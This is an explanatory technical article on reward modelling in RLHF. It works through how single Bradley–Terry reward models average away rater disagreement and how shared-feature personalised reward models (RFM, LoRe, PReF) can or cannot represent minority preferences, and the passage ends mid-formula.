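# Learning shared preference features from many raters, and whether they can represent minority preferences

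## Preference comparisons and the single reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model, usually a large language model, on people's comparisons of its outputs. Raters read two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their picks, and the language model then learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Developers usually pool all their raters' comparisons and fit one reward model to them.

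But raters often disagree without either being mistaken, as when one wants a short answer and another a thorough one. In 2025, several research groups proposed reward models that record which rater made each comparison. These models learn a set of numerical features shared by all raters and describe each person by the weight they put on each feature. A new user then needs to make only a few dozen comparisons. This looks attractive for someone with unusual preferences, but the obvious worry is that nearly all the data used to learn the features came from other people.

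### From comparisons to a trained model

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides RLHF into three steps. Developers first train a base model, which can only continue a text, on questions and answers until it follows instructions. They then collect comparisons and train the reward model on them. Finally, the language model generates many responses, the reward model scores each one, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring kinds of response more likely. RLHF is now one stage of a longer training process that also includes reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Within that process, RLHF mainly shapes style, tone and other qualities that are hard to write down as rules.

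This is also why the data consists of comparisons. People who could not write a good answer, or explain what makes one good, can often still tell which of two is better. Typically a rater sees a prompt with two responses and marks a point on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", sometimes with a tie in the middle. Developers commonly reduce the mark to a simple choice before training, which discards the strength of the preference. The chosen response may still be incorrect, since it only has to be better than the other one.

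Each comparison is stored as a record with a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. In the ordinary pipeline, this record contains nothing about the rater who made the choice.

### The Bradley–Terry model on one comparison

To turn choices into scores, developers need an assumption about how the two relate. Nearly all of them use the Bradley–Terry model, which makes the chance of preferring one response depend on the difference in reward:

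$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ and $y'$ are the two responses, $r$ is the reward, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Only the difference matters, so adding 10 to every reward changes nothing. The reward model itself is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number. Training adjusts it to minimise, over all comparisons, the loss

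$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x,y_{\text{rejected}})\big).$$

Suppose someone asks how to keep a houseplant alive, and the reward model scores a two-sentence answer 1.5 and a full page of advice 0.5. The gap is 1, so the predicted chance that a rater prefers the short answer is $\sigma(1) = 0.731$. If the rater picks the short answer, the loss is $-\log 0.731 = 0.313$, and its gradient with respect to the gap has magnitude $1 - 0.731 = 0.269$, so the training step widens the gap. If the rater picks the long answer, the loss is 1.313 and the gradient has magnitude 0.731, so the step narrows the gap.

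Now let many raters judge the same pair. The two forces balance when 73.1% of them pick the short answer. In general, if a share $p$ of the raters prefers one response, the best-fitting gap is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which comes to 1.386 for a vote of 80 to 20 and to 0.040 for a vote of 51 to 49. (A real network ties the scores of different responses together through its parameters, so it hits these values only approximately.)

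### What the average leaves out

The balance of forces is an average over people. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, write the assumption out:

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{H}\big[P(y \succ y' \mid x, H)\big]$$

where $H$ is a person drawn at random from the population. A single reward model estimates the left-hand side. It ignores how much the quantity inside the brackets varies from person to person, and Barreto and colleagues compare this to postulating one user whose preferences are everybody's average.

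Two populations can both vote 80 to 20 for the short answer but differ in how much their members disagree. In the first, every person picks the short answer 80% of the time. In the second, four people in five always pick it and the fifth never does. The variance between people in the chance of picking it is zero in the first population and 0.16 in the second. A single reward model fits the same reward gap between the two answers, 1.386, in both populations.

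*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Bradley–Terry model can represent disagreement only by shrinking the margin between two rewards, so a small margin may mean that raters have weak preferences or that they are split into two opposed camps. Adding raters does not help if each contributes only one comparison. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, notes that such data cannot distinguish a population in which everyone is indifferent from one split evenly between strong opposing preferences.

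When several raters have judged the same pair, many developers also discard the margin and keep only the majority's choice, so an 80-to-20 vote enters training as if it had been unanimous.

The missing information can matter a great deal to people in the minority. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a comparison but isn't given to the reward model. Their main example is the rater's identity. They imagine a chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. RLHF on the users' comparisons trains the chatbot to mention the grant less, which benefits the majority slightly but deprives poorer students of information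 they need to see how they could afford college.

Suppose 80% of users gain 1 unit from the other content and nothing from the Pell Grant, while the remaining 20% gain 10 units from the Pell Grant and nothing from the other content. The Pell Grant has the higher average benefit, 2 units against 0.8. But if each user picks whichever benefits them more, the comparisons favour the other content by 80 to 20, because a comparison records which option a user prefers, not by how much.

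A single reward model does not always side with the majority. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, in the idealised case of unlimited data and freely adjustable rewards, it ranks responses by their Borda count: the average probability that people prefer a response to the others on offer. Borda counts favour compromise. Suppose 55% of people rank three responses A, B, C and the other 45% rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to B, yet B has the higher count, 0.725 against 0.55, because nobody ranks it last. A large minority can therefore shift the result towards a response it finds acceptable. With these rankings, A has the higher count once the first group exceeds two thirds of the population, and at 80 to 20 it leads by 0.8 to 0.6.

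### Choosing before and after the user is known

When there are only two possible responses and users disagree about which is better, no compromise is available. Barreto and colleagues consider a subjective question for which 51% of the audience prefer the first response and 49% prefer the second. A system that cannot tell users apart can always give the first response, which leaves 49% of users unhappy every time, or choose at random in proportion to the votes, which leaves every user unhappy about half of the time.

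Where a trained language model lands between these two depends on how strongly the last step of RLHF favours high-reward responses. In Halpern and colleagues' idealised solution, the trained model produces a response with probability proportional to its original probability times $e^{\beta r}$, where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ sets how strongly training favours it. If the model originally gave two responses equally often and their rewards differ by 1.386, the gap for an 80-to-20 split, the odds become 4 to 1 at $\beta = 1$, which reproduces the vote. At $\beta = 5$ they become 1,024 to 1, so the model almost never gives the response that the 20% prefer. For a 51-to-49 split the odds grow more slowly, reaching only 1.2 to 1 at $\beta = 5$ and about 55 to 1 at $\beta = 100$.

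How much would it help to know the user? Barreto and colleagues answer with a game. A player picks one of two responses, a user then arrives at random, and the player earns 1 if the user prefers the chosen response and 0 otherwise. Let $z$ be the probability that the arriving user prefers the first response; it differs from user to user. A player who has to pick before seeing the user can do no better than always pick the response with the higher average, which earns $\max(\mathbb{E}[z],\, 1-\mathbb{E}[z])$. Now reverse the order, so that the user arrives first and the player knows that user's $z$. The player earns $\mathbb{E}[\max(z,\, 1-z)]$, and

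$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(z,\, 1-z)\big] \;\ge\; \max\big(\mathbb{E}[z],\, 1-\mathbb{E}[z]\big).$$

The inequality holds because, for each user, the larger of $z$ and $1-z$ is at least as big as either one, and averaging preserves this.

Four versions of the game show where the advantage comes from. In each, one group makes up 80% of the users and the other 20%.

| $z$ in the 80% group | $z$ in the 20% group | Earned when picking first | Earned when the user is known |
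|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Knowing the user doesn't help in the first two rows. The groups in the second row differ quite a lot, but both still lean toward the same response, so it serves them both. Knowing the user helps only when the groups fall on opposite sides of one half, and then only the smaller group benefits. In the last row, the 80% were already getting the response they wanted every time, while the 20% never got theirs and now always do.

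This is hard to see in the average when the group is small. If the dissenting group were 1% of the users, knowing the user would raise average earnings only from 0.99 to 1.00, even though that group's earnings would rise from 0 to 1. Many experiments would be unlikely to detect such a small difference in the average. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), another recent survey, gives a more extreme case of the same problem. Two groups of equal size choose option A with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and a model predicts 0.2 for the first group and 0.8 for the second. The model is badly wrong about both groups, but its predictions average to 0.5, which is exactly the rate at which the whole population chooses A.

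The game also overstates the informed player's advantage, because that player knows $z$ exactly, while a real system has to infer a user's preferences from a handful of comparisons. In the last row of the table, a system that identifies the user's group correctly with probability $q$, whichever group it is, scores $q$ on average, so it has to be right more than 80% of the time to beat a policy of always giving the majority's response. A system that is right 75% of the time lowers the average from 80% to 75% but raises the minority's share of satisfactory responses from zero to 75%. Whether that counts as an improvement is a question about fairness that accuracy alone can't settle.

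### Disagreement in real comparison data

All of this matters because raters often disagree. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, measured agreement in MultiPref, a public dataset in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each of 10,461 pairs of responses. The two experts disagreed on 50.1% of pairs. On the 2,885 pairs where the experts agreed with each other and the crowdworkers did too, the two groups chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Yet both groups' judgements produced the same ranking of the six language models that had written the responses, because averaging cancelled out the disagreement. This may be part of why developers could overlook it for so long.

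Such figures do not show how much of the disagreement is a difference in preferences. Experts may spot errors that crowdworkers miss, and people click carelessly. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some recorded choices reflect no underlying preference. Lambert lists whether to treat disagreement as noise or as signal among the field's open questions. To the extent that it is noise, the first row of the table applies, so averaging is appropriate and a model that tailors its rewards to each rater is fitting noise.

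Few datasets allow anyone to check this. Jha tried two other well-known datasets, PRISM and HelpSteer2, but could use neither, because no two people rate the same item in PRISM and HelpSteer2 doesn't include rater identities.

The single reward model is still the normal choice, and *Open Rubric System* (2026) describes scalar reward models, which output one number, as the standard in RLHF pipelines. Researchers have become more critical of what that number represents. Halpern and colleagues write that the usual approach treats raters as interchangeable and their conflicts as noisy observations of a common truth. They grant that this has worked well on tasks where raters largely agree. But when raters want different things, they argue, fitting the reward model becomes a way of aggregating preferences as well as estimating them, with a voting rule that nobody explicitly chose. Wu and Bodhwani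 acknowledge that combining judgements into one signal is useful when a system must eventually take a single action.

As a remedy, Barreto and colleagues propose first labeling each comparison with an anonymous number for the rater who made it, so that a developer can model what each person prefers. No user will supply the thousands of comparisons needed to fit a separate reward model, so all raters share the same features, and only the weights on those features differ from person to person.

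A reward model that records which rater made each comparison and learns features shared by all raters may or may not represent people who differ from most of them. Other people's comparisons may teach the model to recognise brevity, caution or a formal tone far better than one person's thirty comparisons could, and that person then only has to indicate how much each feature matters. But if few raters care about what this person cares about, training may never produce a feature for it, and no choice of weights on the learned features can then represent that preference.

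## How shared reward features are learned and fitted to a new user

Barreto and colleagues call their design the reward-feature model (RFM). It gives each person $h$ a reward function of their own:

$$r_h(x,y) = \langle \phi(x,y), w_h \rangle = \sum_{i=1}^{d} w_{h,i}\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

Here $\phi(x,y)$ is a list of $d$ reward features, which are numbers that a neural network computes from the prompt and the response, and $w_h$ is the person's weight vector. A positive weight means the person likes responses that score high on that feature, a negative weight means they dislike them, and a weight near zero means they don't care about the feature. The features are the same for everybody and can depend on the text in complicated ways.

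Barreto and colleagues built the model from Gemma 1.1 2B, an open language model with about two billion parameters. They replaced its last layer with $d$ parallel ones, so that it outputs $d$ numbers for each response instead of one. In many of their experiments $d$ is 32, so everyone shares the roughly two billion parameters and each person adds 32 numbers.

### Training on labelled comparisons

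Training minimises the same kind of loss as for a single reward model, except that each comparison goes through the weights of the rater who made it:

$$L(\theta, W) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{comparisons}} \log \sigma\big(\langle \phi_\theta(x,y_{\text{chosen}}) - \phi_\theta(x,y_{\text{rejected}}),\; w_h\rangle\big)$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the network's parameters, $W$ the table of all the raters' weight vectors, and $N$ the number of comparisons. (The formula printed in the paper omits $\sigma$, which must be a slip, since the inner product can be negative and the logarithm would then be undefined.) Gradient descent adjusts $\theta$ and $W$ together. After training, the developer keeps the features and needs the raters' weights only if the raters will also use the system.

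Computing the loss requires knowing who made each comparison. Pooling people's comparisons can mean putting them in one dataset with or without rater labels, and the two lead to very different features. Suppose three raters each judge two pairs of answers. Ada always prefers the shorter answer, Ben the longer one and Cleo the more casual one.

| Pair | Ada picks | Ben picks | Cleo picks |
|---|---|---|---|
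| Short and casual, or long and formal | short and casual | long and formal | short and casual |
| Short and formal, or long and casual | short and formal | long and casual | long and casual |

Without the labels, we know only that the casual answer won both pairs by two votes to one. A single reward model fits a gap of $\log 2 = 0.693$ in favour of the casual answer in each pair and learns no preference about length, although two of the three raters care only about length. Ada's and Ben's votes cancel and look like noise around a mild shared taste for casual writing. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) describes the same cancellation between one user who prefers formal responses and another who prefers casual ones.

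With the labels, two features are enough to reproduce all six choices. One measures brevity and the other casualness, and the weights are $(1, 0)$ for Ada, $(-1, 0)$ for Ben and $(0, 1)$ for Cleo.

Disagreement between raters shapes the features, as one step of training on the first pair shows. Suppose the raters already have these weights but the features are still poor, so the short casual answer scores only 0.2 higher than the long formal one on the first feature and 0.1 higher on the second.

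- For Ada the reward gap is 0.2, so the predicted chance that she picks the short answer is 55%. She does pick it, and the remaining error of 0.45 pushes the difference on the first feature up.
- For Ben the gap is −0.2 and the predicted chance is 45%, but he picks the long answer. His reward gap has to fall further, and because his weight on the first feature is negative, the way to lower it is again to push the difference on that feature up, by another 0.45.
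- For Cleo the gap is 0.1 and the predicted chance is 52.5%. Cleo picks the short casual answer, which pushes the difference on the second feature up by 0.475.

If the network could change these differences freely, a step size of 0.1 would raise them from 0.2 to 0.29 and from 0.1 to about 0.15. The same step moves Ada's first weight from 1 to 1.009 and Ben's from −1 to −1.009.

So two people who disagree about every answer both help the network learn to measure length. A minority that wants the opposite of what most people want can therefore benefit from the majority's data. Cleo's criterion is unrelated to length, so only Cleo's data trains the second feature.

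The three raters in the example started with different weights. If they had started with the same weights, the changes to the features from Ada's and Ben's choices would nearly cancel, as in a single reward model. Ada's and Ben's weights would still diverge, because each choice moves the rater's weight vector towards the features of the chosen answer and away from those of the rejected one.

Barreto and colleagues tested whether the labels are needed. They trained an ordinary reward model without them, froze everything except its last layer, and fitted a separate last layer to each new user. The adapted model predicted users' choices about as well as the reward model with no personalisation, and clearly worse than an RFM. They conclude that features learned without distinguishing raters cannot capture how people vary. That is plausible, but some of the gap could also come from fitting too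 many weights to too little data. The ordinary model's last layer takes 1,024 inputs, so the test fitted 1,024 weights per user from ten comparisons, while the RFM fitted 32.

### Fitting a new user

Once the features are trained, the developer freezes $\theta$ and asks the new user for some comparisons. The developer then fits a new weight vector for that user by minimising the same loss over those comparisons alone.

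Suppose the features measure brevity and casualness, and a new user, Dara, makes seven comparisons. In four, the answers differ only in brevity, by one unit, and Dara picks the shorter answer three times. In the other three, they differ only in casualness, again by one unit, and Dara picks the more casual answer once. The best weight on brevity is $\log 3 = 1.10$, which predicts a 3-in-4 chance of picking the shorter answer. The best weight on casualness is $\log\frac{1}{2} = -0.69$, which predicts a 1-in-3 chance of picking the more casual answer. These weights also give predictions for pairs unlike any of the seven. If one answer is one unit shorter than the other but two units more casual, its reward minus the other's is $\log 3 + 2\log\frac{1}{2} = -0.29$, so the chance that Dara picks it is 43%.

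Real pairs differ on all the features at once, so the weights have to be estimated together, but fitting them is still ordinary logistic regression. Its loss is convex, so gradient descent cannot get stuck in a false minimum. Training the features and weights together has no such guarantee, because they multiply each other. If all the weights and feature differences were zero, for example, neither would receive any gradient and training would never start. Barreto and colleagues accept this harder training, which a developer does once with plenty of data and computing power, to make the adaptation step as simple as possible.

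When a user's choices are very consistent, there may be no best finite weight. Had Dara picked the shorter answer all four times, a larger weight on brevity would always fit better. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) adds a penalty on the squared length of the weight vector, which guarantees exactly one solution. At Freedman's penalty strength, four unanimous choices would give Dara a weight of 1.04 on brevity, and a single choice would give 0.40. The penalty therefore makes a user who has answered few questions look nearly indifferent, rather than like the average rater.

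Lee and colleagues object to fitting each new user in isolation and settling on a single best guess. A handful of comparisons fits many different weight vectors, and a single guess doesn't show how uncertain it is. In their method, a second network takes the user's comparisons and outputs a probability distribution over preferences. The method compares this distribution with a set of learned preference types, one for each feature, and gives more weight to the features whose types are closer to it. It also moves predictions closer to 50% when a user's features disagree. Suppose a user puts half their weight on each of two features, and one scores a response 3 points higher than the alternative while the other scores it 1 point lower. The average gap is 1, from which an ordinary model would predict a 73% chance that the user picks the response. Their model predicts 65%.

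Lee and colleagues want users with little data to benefit from patterns common in the population. This could disadvantage an unusual user, because the method always divides the weights among preference types learned from the raters, even when the user resembles none of them.

### Why the features need no names

Barreto and colleagues stress that no one ever has to say what they care about. The features are whatever scores make the raters' choices predictable.

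In earlier robotics work, researchers usually wrote the features by hand and learned only the weights from comparisons. Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021), in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, started with four such features for a simulated car, such as keeping to a lane and avoiding collisions. They then used a small neural network to learn a fifth feature separately for each of 15 people, from 100 comparisons per person. The extra feature improved predictions for 14 of them, by 2% to 21%, so the hand-written list had missed things that people cared about. But the network took only about four numbers as input, such as the car's speed and heading. A reward model has to learn features from text, which takes far more comparisons than one person will make, so its features are learned from many people's comparisons and shared between them.

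A feature learned from choices may not correspond to anything that has a name. Suppose the network computes brevity plus casualness as its first feature and brevity minus casualness as its second. Dara's weights of 1.10 and −0.69 on the original features become 0.20 and 0.90 on the mixed ones, and every response gets exactly the same reward as before. The same holds for any mixing of the features that can be reversed. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, write this in one line. If $R$ is an invertible matrix, then

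$$w_h^\top \phi = (w_h^\top R^{-1})(R\,\phi),$$

so the features $R\phi$ fit the data exactly as well as $\phi$ once the weights undo the mixing. Choices alone can't tell the two apart. A penalty on the length of the weight vectors removes some of this freedom, but not rotations, which leave lengths unchanged.

Barreto and colleagues write that each feature can be interpreted as a criterion people use to express their preferences. This claim is too strong for individual features, because nothing in training makes each criterion correspond to a single feature. Freedman more carefully says that the learned features are not inherently interpretable.

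People can still try to name the features afterwards. Shenfeld and colleagues computed the main directions in which the features varied across a set of responses, took the responses at the two ends of each direction, and asked GPT-4 what distinguished them. Some of the labels closely matched the traits they had used to build their simulated users, including "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness". However, a criterion missing from such a list may still be present as a combination of several features. To find out whether the model can represent a given preference, one has to check whether any weighting of all the features reproduces it.

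### From recommender systems to LoRe

The idea of describing many people by a few shared quantities is much older than language models. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, trace it to recommender systems and in particular to collaborative ranking, which predicts how each of many users would rank a large set of items when each user has compared only a few. Imagine a table $P$ with a row for each of $N$ users and a column for each of $M$ items, where each entry is the reward that the user gets from the item. Most of the table is unknown. Collaborative ranking assumes that it is the product of two much smaller tables,

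$$P = WR,$$

where $W$ holds $B$ weights for each user and $R$ holds $B$ scores for each item, with $B$ far smaller than $N$ or $M$. With 1,000 users, 10,000 items and $B = 5$, this replaces ten million unknown numbers with 55,000. Each user's comparisons help to pin down the item scores, and these in turn help to predict every other user's choices.

This scheme does not directly apply to language models, because the items are every possible pair of prompt and response, and no table could have a column for each. Bose and colleagues therefore replace the table of item scores with a function that computes the $B$ scores from the text. The function can also score a response that nobody has seen.

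Their method, LoRe (short for low-rank reward modelling), has nearly the same architecture as RFM, and the two groups developed them at the same time. Unlike RFM's weights, LoRe's cannot be negative and must sum to one, so a person's reward is a weighted average of the features. If a LoRe feature rewards brevity, no permitted weight can make it penalize brevity for Ben, so he would need a second feature that rewards length. An RFM can represent both Ada and Ben with one feature by giving them weights of opposite sign. Barreto and colleagues describe the restriction as slight but potentially relevant. Freedman, who builds on LoRe, removes the restriction so that some people can put negative weight on what others value.

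Bose and colleagues also train much less of the model in their experiments. They freeze an existing reward model and learn only a linear map from its 4,096 internal numbers to the $B$ features. With ten features and 1,000 raters, that comes to about 51,000 trainable numbers. Training so few numbers takes little compute and limits overfitting, but the features can only recombine what the existing reward model extracts from the text, and that model learned from comparisons without rater labels. Bose and colleagues mention retraining the earlier layers as an option for developers with more data.

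LoRe's training loss averages over each rater's comparisons before adding up the raters, so someone who made ten comparisons counts as much as someone who made a thousand. Shenfeld and colleagues add up all comparisons directly, which gives raters who made more comparisons more influence over the features. With their method, a small group has even less influence if its members also tend to contribute fewer comparisons each.

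### PReF: a better start and better questions

Shenfeld and colleagues use the same linear formula with unrestricted weights in their version, Personalization via Reward Factorization (PReF). They focus mostly on making training reliable and adaptation quick.

Shenfeld and colleagues first arrange the raters' choices in a table with a row for each rater and a column for each pair of responses. Each entry is 1 if the rater picked the first response and 0 if they picked the second. Singular value decomposition, a standard linear algebra method, finds the few patterns that account for most of the table and gives a starting weight vector for each rater and starting feature differences for each pair. They train the network to reproduce these differences from the text, then adjust the network and the weights together using the usual loss, with a penalty on long weight vectors. Results varied more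 between training runs when they left out either these starting values or the penalty.

This works best when many raters have judged the same pairs, but most public datasets lack that overlap. Shenfeld and colleagues call the learning problem ill-posed without it. PRISM, a dataset of conversations with 1,500 people around the world, has no overlap, so they used a language model to simulate the choices of 50 participants for each pair. Bose and colleagues trained LoRe on the real PRISM choices, without overlap. They could do this because the features are functions of the text, so two raters who judged different short answers can still both inform a feature for brevity. But two choices may then differ because the people differ or because the texts do, and the model can separate these causes only by generalising across texts.

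To adapt to a new user, PReF chooses each question based on the user's earlier answers. If Dara has compared four pairs that differ in brevity and none that differ in casualness, another question about brevity would add little information. PReF looks for the direction in feature space in which the user's weights are least certain and generates two responses that differ along it. In the paper's tests, 15 questions chosen this way worked better than 40 random ones.

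PReF measures uncertainty only about the weights on the features it already has, which limits this efficiency for someone with an unusual preference. If two responses differ only in something that none of the features measures, their feature differences are all zero. The method then gives no value to asking the user to compare them, even if that is the question the user most wants to answer.

| | RFM | LoRe | PReF |
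|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Barreto and colleagues | Bose and colleagues | Shenfeld and colleagues |
| What computes the features | a retrained language model | a linear map on a frozen reward model | a small language model with a linear output layer |
| Weights | any numbers | non-negative, summing to one | any numbers, with a penalty on length |
| Number of features | often 32 | between 2 and 50, by validation | 6 or 8 |
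| New user's questions | random | random | chosen to reduce uncertainty |

### How many features to learn

If $d$ is too small, the features cannot cover everything raters care about. With one feature, Ada, Ben and Cleo could differ only in how much they like or dislike a single quality, and no single quality explains all three raters' choices.

If $d$ is too large, the raters don't have to share features. In the extreme case, there are as many features as raters, and each rater puts all their weight on their own feature. Barreto and colleagues point out that this amounts to a separate reward model for each rater. The model might fit the training data very well, but each feature would be learned from one person's comparisons and might capture that person's quirks rather than anything useful to others. A larger $d$ also means fitting more weights to a new user from the same few answers.

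Developers choose $d$ by trying several values. Bose and colleagues pick the value that best predicts comparisons held back from training. Shenfeld and colleagues found that, with 40 comparisons per new user, using more than six features improved results little on PRISM. The singular values of the table of choices, which measure how much each pattern contributes, also levelled off at around six, and Shenfeld and colleagues suggest using this levelling-off as a shortcut for choosing $d$. Barreto and colleagues found that their model worked best for diverse users when it had at least 32 features, although they had constructed those users from only 13 criteria. The right number therefore depends on the training method as well as on how many things people care about. A feature that only a few raters need also adds little to average accuracy, so developers who choose $d$ by that measure may leave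 it out.

Because the reward is a simple sum, a developer can also add a feature by hand. Barreto and colleagues suggest doing this for widely agreed qualities such as safety and factual accuracy. The same method would work for a criterion that matters to a small group, as long as someone knows about it and can measure it.

### From a personal reward to a personal response

A reward model only scores responses, so the user's weights still have to influence what the language model writes. In the simplest method, best-of-$n$, the language model writes several responses and the user sees the one that the personal reward model scores highest. Barreto and colleagues did this with up to 40 candidates per prompt. The method requires no further training, and they note that it limits the harm from a strange reward, since the user only sees responses the ordinary model would have written. For the same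 reason, it cannot help a user whose preferred kind of response never appears among the candidates.

Other methods change how the text is generated. In the idealised solution to RLHF, a response's probability is proportional to its original probability times an exponential function of its reward. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, this exponential is a product of one factor per feature. A developer can therefore train one language model per feature and combine them using any user's weights, without training a new model for each user. With LoRe's weights, the combination is a weighted geometric average of the models' probabilities, rescaled to sum to one. Calculating it exactly would require considering every possible response, so practical methods approximate it during generation.

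### Fixed features and changing values

Freedman's Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment uses the same architecture for decisions that affect many people at once, and it has three stages. First, developers learn shared features and a weight vector for each participant. Second, when the system has to respond, a language model proposes several options, a "jury" of personal reward models ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. Third, as society's values change, developers ask new participants a few questions, fit their weights on the same frozen features, and add the resulting reward models to the jury pool.

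Aggregation is more transparent than with a single reward model, because anyone can see how each juror ranked the options and the developers have to choose a voting rule deliberately. Each ranking depends only on the direction of a juror's weight vector, so jurors with very strong preferences get no more say than those with mild ones.

Freedman tested this on simulated people from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, whose values were combinations of six moral concerns such as care, loyalty and purity. The fitted weights ranked pairs of responses the same way as the simulated people's true values 86% to 91% of the time. When all the jurors came from one century, the four voting rules Freedman compared usually produced the same winner. With mixed juries, they did so for only one question out of three. For a question about marriage, two of the rules most often selected one response and the other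 two selected another. So even when everyone's preferences are fitted accurately, the choice of voting rule can affect whose preferences prevail.

The demonstration did not test whether learned features would still work if people's values changed, because Freedman specified the six features by hand and built every simulated person from them. Freedman also proves a limit on how far a regularly refreshed jury can drift from the population it represents. The limit depends on errors in the fitted weights, the size of the jury, and how quickly values change relative to how long jurors serve. But the proof represents each person by the weights on the frozen features that best approximate their true preferences. If people come to care about something those features don't measure, the jury can stay within the limit and still fail to reflect the change.

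## What shared features can and cannot express

A new user's comparisons change only the weights, so the features fixed during training limit what the model can predict about that person. Suppose a user named Emil listens to responses through a screen reader, which reads text aloud. Emil likes short answers but cares even more that they contain no tables, which are tedious to follow by ear. An RFM whose features measure only brevity and casualness can learn that Emil likes short answers but not that Emil dislikes tables.

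### The span and the residual

Only differences in reward affect choices. For a pair of responses, write $\Delta r$ for the difference in a person's true reward and $\Delta\phi$ for the list of differences in the learned features. Let $w^*$ be the weight vector that brings $\langle w, \Delta\phi\rangle$ closest to $\Delta r$, in average squared distance over the pairs the person might see. Then

$$\Delta r = \langle w^*, \Delta\phi\rangle + \Delta e.$$

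The first term lies in the span of the features, and $\Delta e$ is the residual. The residual is uncorrelated with every feature, because otherwise changing the weights would shrink it further. The model can fully represent a person's preferences when the residual is zero for every pair.

The size of the residual depends on the response pairs as well as the person. If responses without tables also tend to be short, the brevity feature predicts part of Emil's dislike of tables, but it fails to do so when a short answer consists of a table.

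### What a missing criterion costs

Suppose reward differences are jointly Gaussian and the person always picks the response with the higher true reward. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the true reward difference and its representable part. The largest share of choices that any weights can predict is then

$$1 - \frac{\arccos(\rho)}{\pi}.$$

To see why, we can treat each pair of responses as a random point in a plane, equally likely to lie in any direction from the centre. The true reward favours the first response on one side of a line through the centre, and the representable reward does so on one side of a second line. The lines cross at an angle of $\arccos(\rho)$. The two rewards disagree only in the two opposite wedges with this angle, which contain a share $\arccos(\rho)/\pi$ of the pairs.

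Let brevity, casualness and the absence of tables be independent with equal variance, and let Emil's weights on them be $(0.6, 0, 0.8)$. Brevity accounts for $0.6^2 = 36\%$ of the variance in Emil's reward, and the absence of tables, the missing criterion, accounts for the other 64%. So $\rho = \sqrt{0.36} = 0.6$, and the model can predict at most about 70% of Emil's choices. Another user, Femi, cares only about the absence of tables, with weights $(0, 0, 1)$, so $\rho = 0$ and the model predicts Femi's choices no better than chance.

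| Share of the person's reward variance in the residual | $\rho$ | Best achievable agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 100% |
| 1% | 0.995 | 97% |
| 10% | 0.949 | 90% |
| 36% | 0.8 | 80% |
| 64% | 0.6 | 70% |
| 100% | 0 | 50% |

Even a small residual is fairly costly, because it decides the close calls. Real choices are also noisy, which lowers all of these figures.

The same correlation determines how much the user gains from personalised responses. Suppose the system writes 40 candidates and shows the user the one with the highest representable reward. If rewards are Gaussian, a fully represented user gets a response 2.16 standard deviations above the average candidate, by that user's own standards. Emil's response is 1.30 standard deviations above, and Femi's is no better than a candidate picked at random.

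### Which errors more answers can cure

A new user's fitted weights differ from $w^*$ because they come from only a few comparisons. Let $\kappa$ be the correlation between the fitted reward and the best reward the model could represent. Since the residual is uncorrelated with the features, the correlation between fitted and true reward is $\rho\kappa$. More comparisons move $\kappa$ towards 1 but do not change $\rho$.

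If $\kappa$ is 0.8 after a few comparisons and 0.98 after many, agreement rises from 80% to 94% for a fully represented user, and from 66% to 70% for Emil. Further comparisons would improve Emil's agreement by almost nothing.

*PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024) reports such a ceiling for an earlier personalised reward model, which describes each user as a weighted average of several learned prototypes. The researchers constructed users from four personas, such as one interested in art and one interested in mathematics, and varied the number of prototypes and the number of comparisons per new user, up to 1,000. With only two prototypes, accuracy levelled off as the number of comparisons grew.

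A developer can easily miss a residual when there are few comparisons. With 32 features and 30 comparisons, some weight vector will usually reproduce all 30 of Femi's answers, because there are at least as many weights as answers. But no weight vector predicts Femi's next answer better than chance. The developer could detect this only by testing on comparisons held back from the fitting.

With many comparisons, Femi's fitted weights shrink towards zero and the model predicts about 50% for every pair, as it would for someone with no preferences. Asking the same questions twice would distinguish the two, since Femi would give the same answers both times and an indifferent person would not.

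### Rare weights on common criteria

Some people are unusual only in how they combine familiar tastes, or in disliking what most people like. If the features measure brevity and casualness, an RFM can represent someone who dislikes both as easily as someone who likes both, by making the weights negative. The residual is zero however rare the combination is, even if no rater had the same weights.

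The raters must not only care about both criteria but also differ in how they weigh one against the other. Suppose every rater valued brevity and casualness equally. A single feature, the sum of the two, would then reproduce all their choices, and learning separate features would not improve the fit. A new user who likes short but formal answers has a reward of brevity minus casualness, which is uncorrelated with that sum, so the learned feature could match this user's choices at most 50% of the time.

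Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, turns this requirement into a theorem about the class of models to which RFM and LoRe belong. Consider the matrix

$$G = \mathbb{E}_h\big[w_h w_h^\top\big],$$

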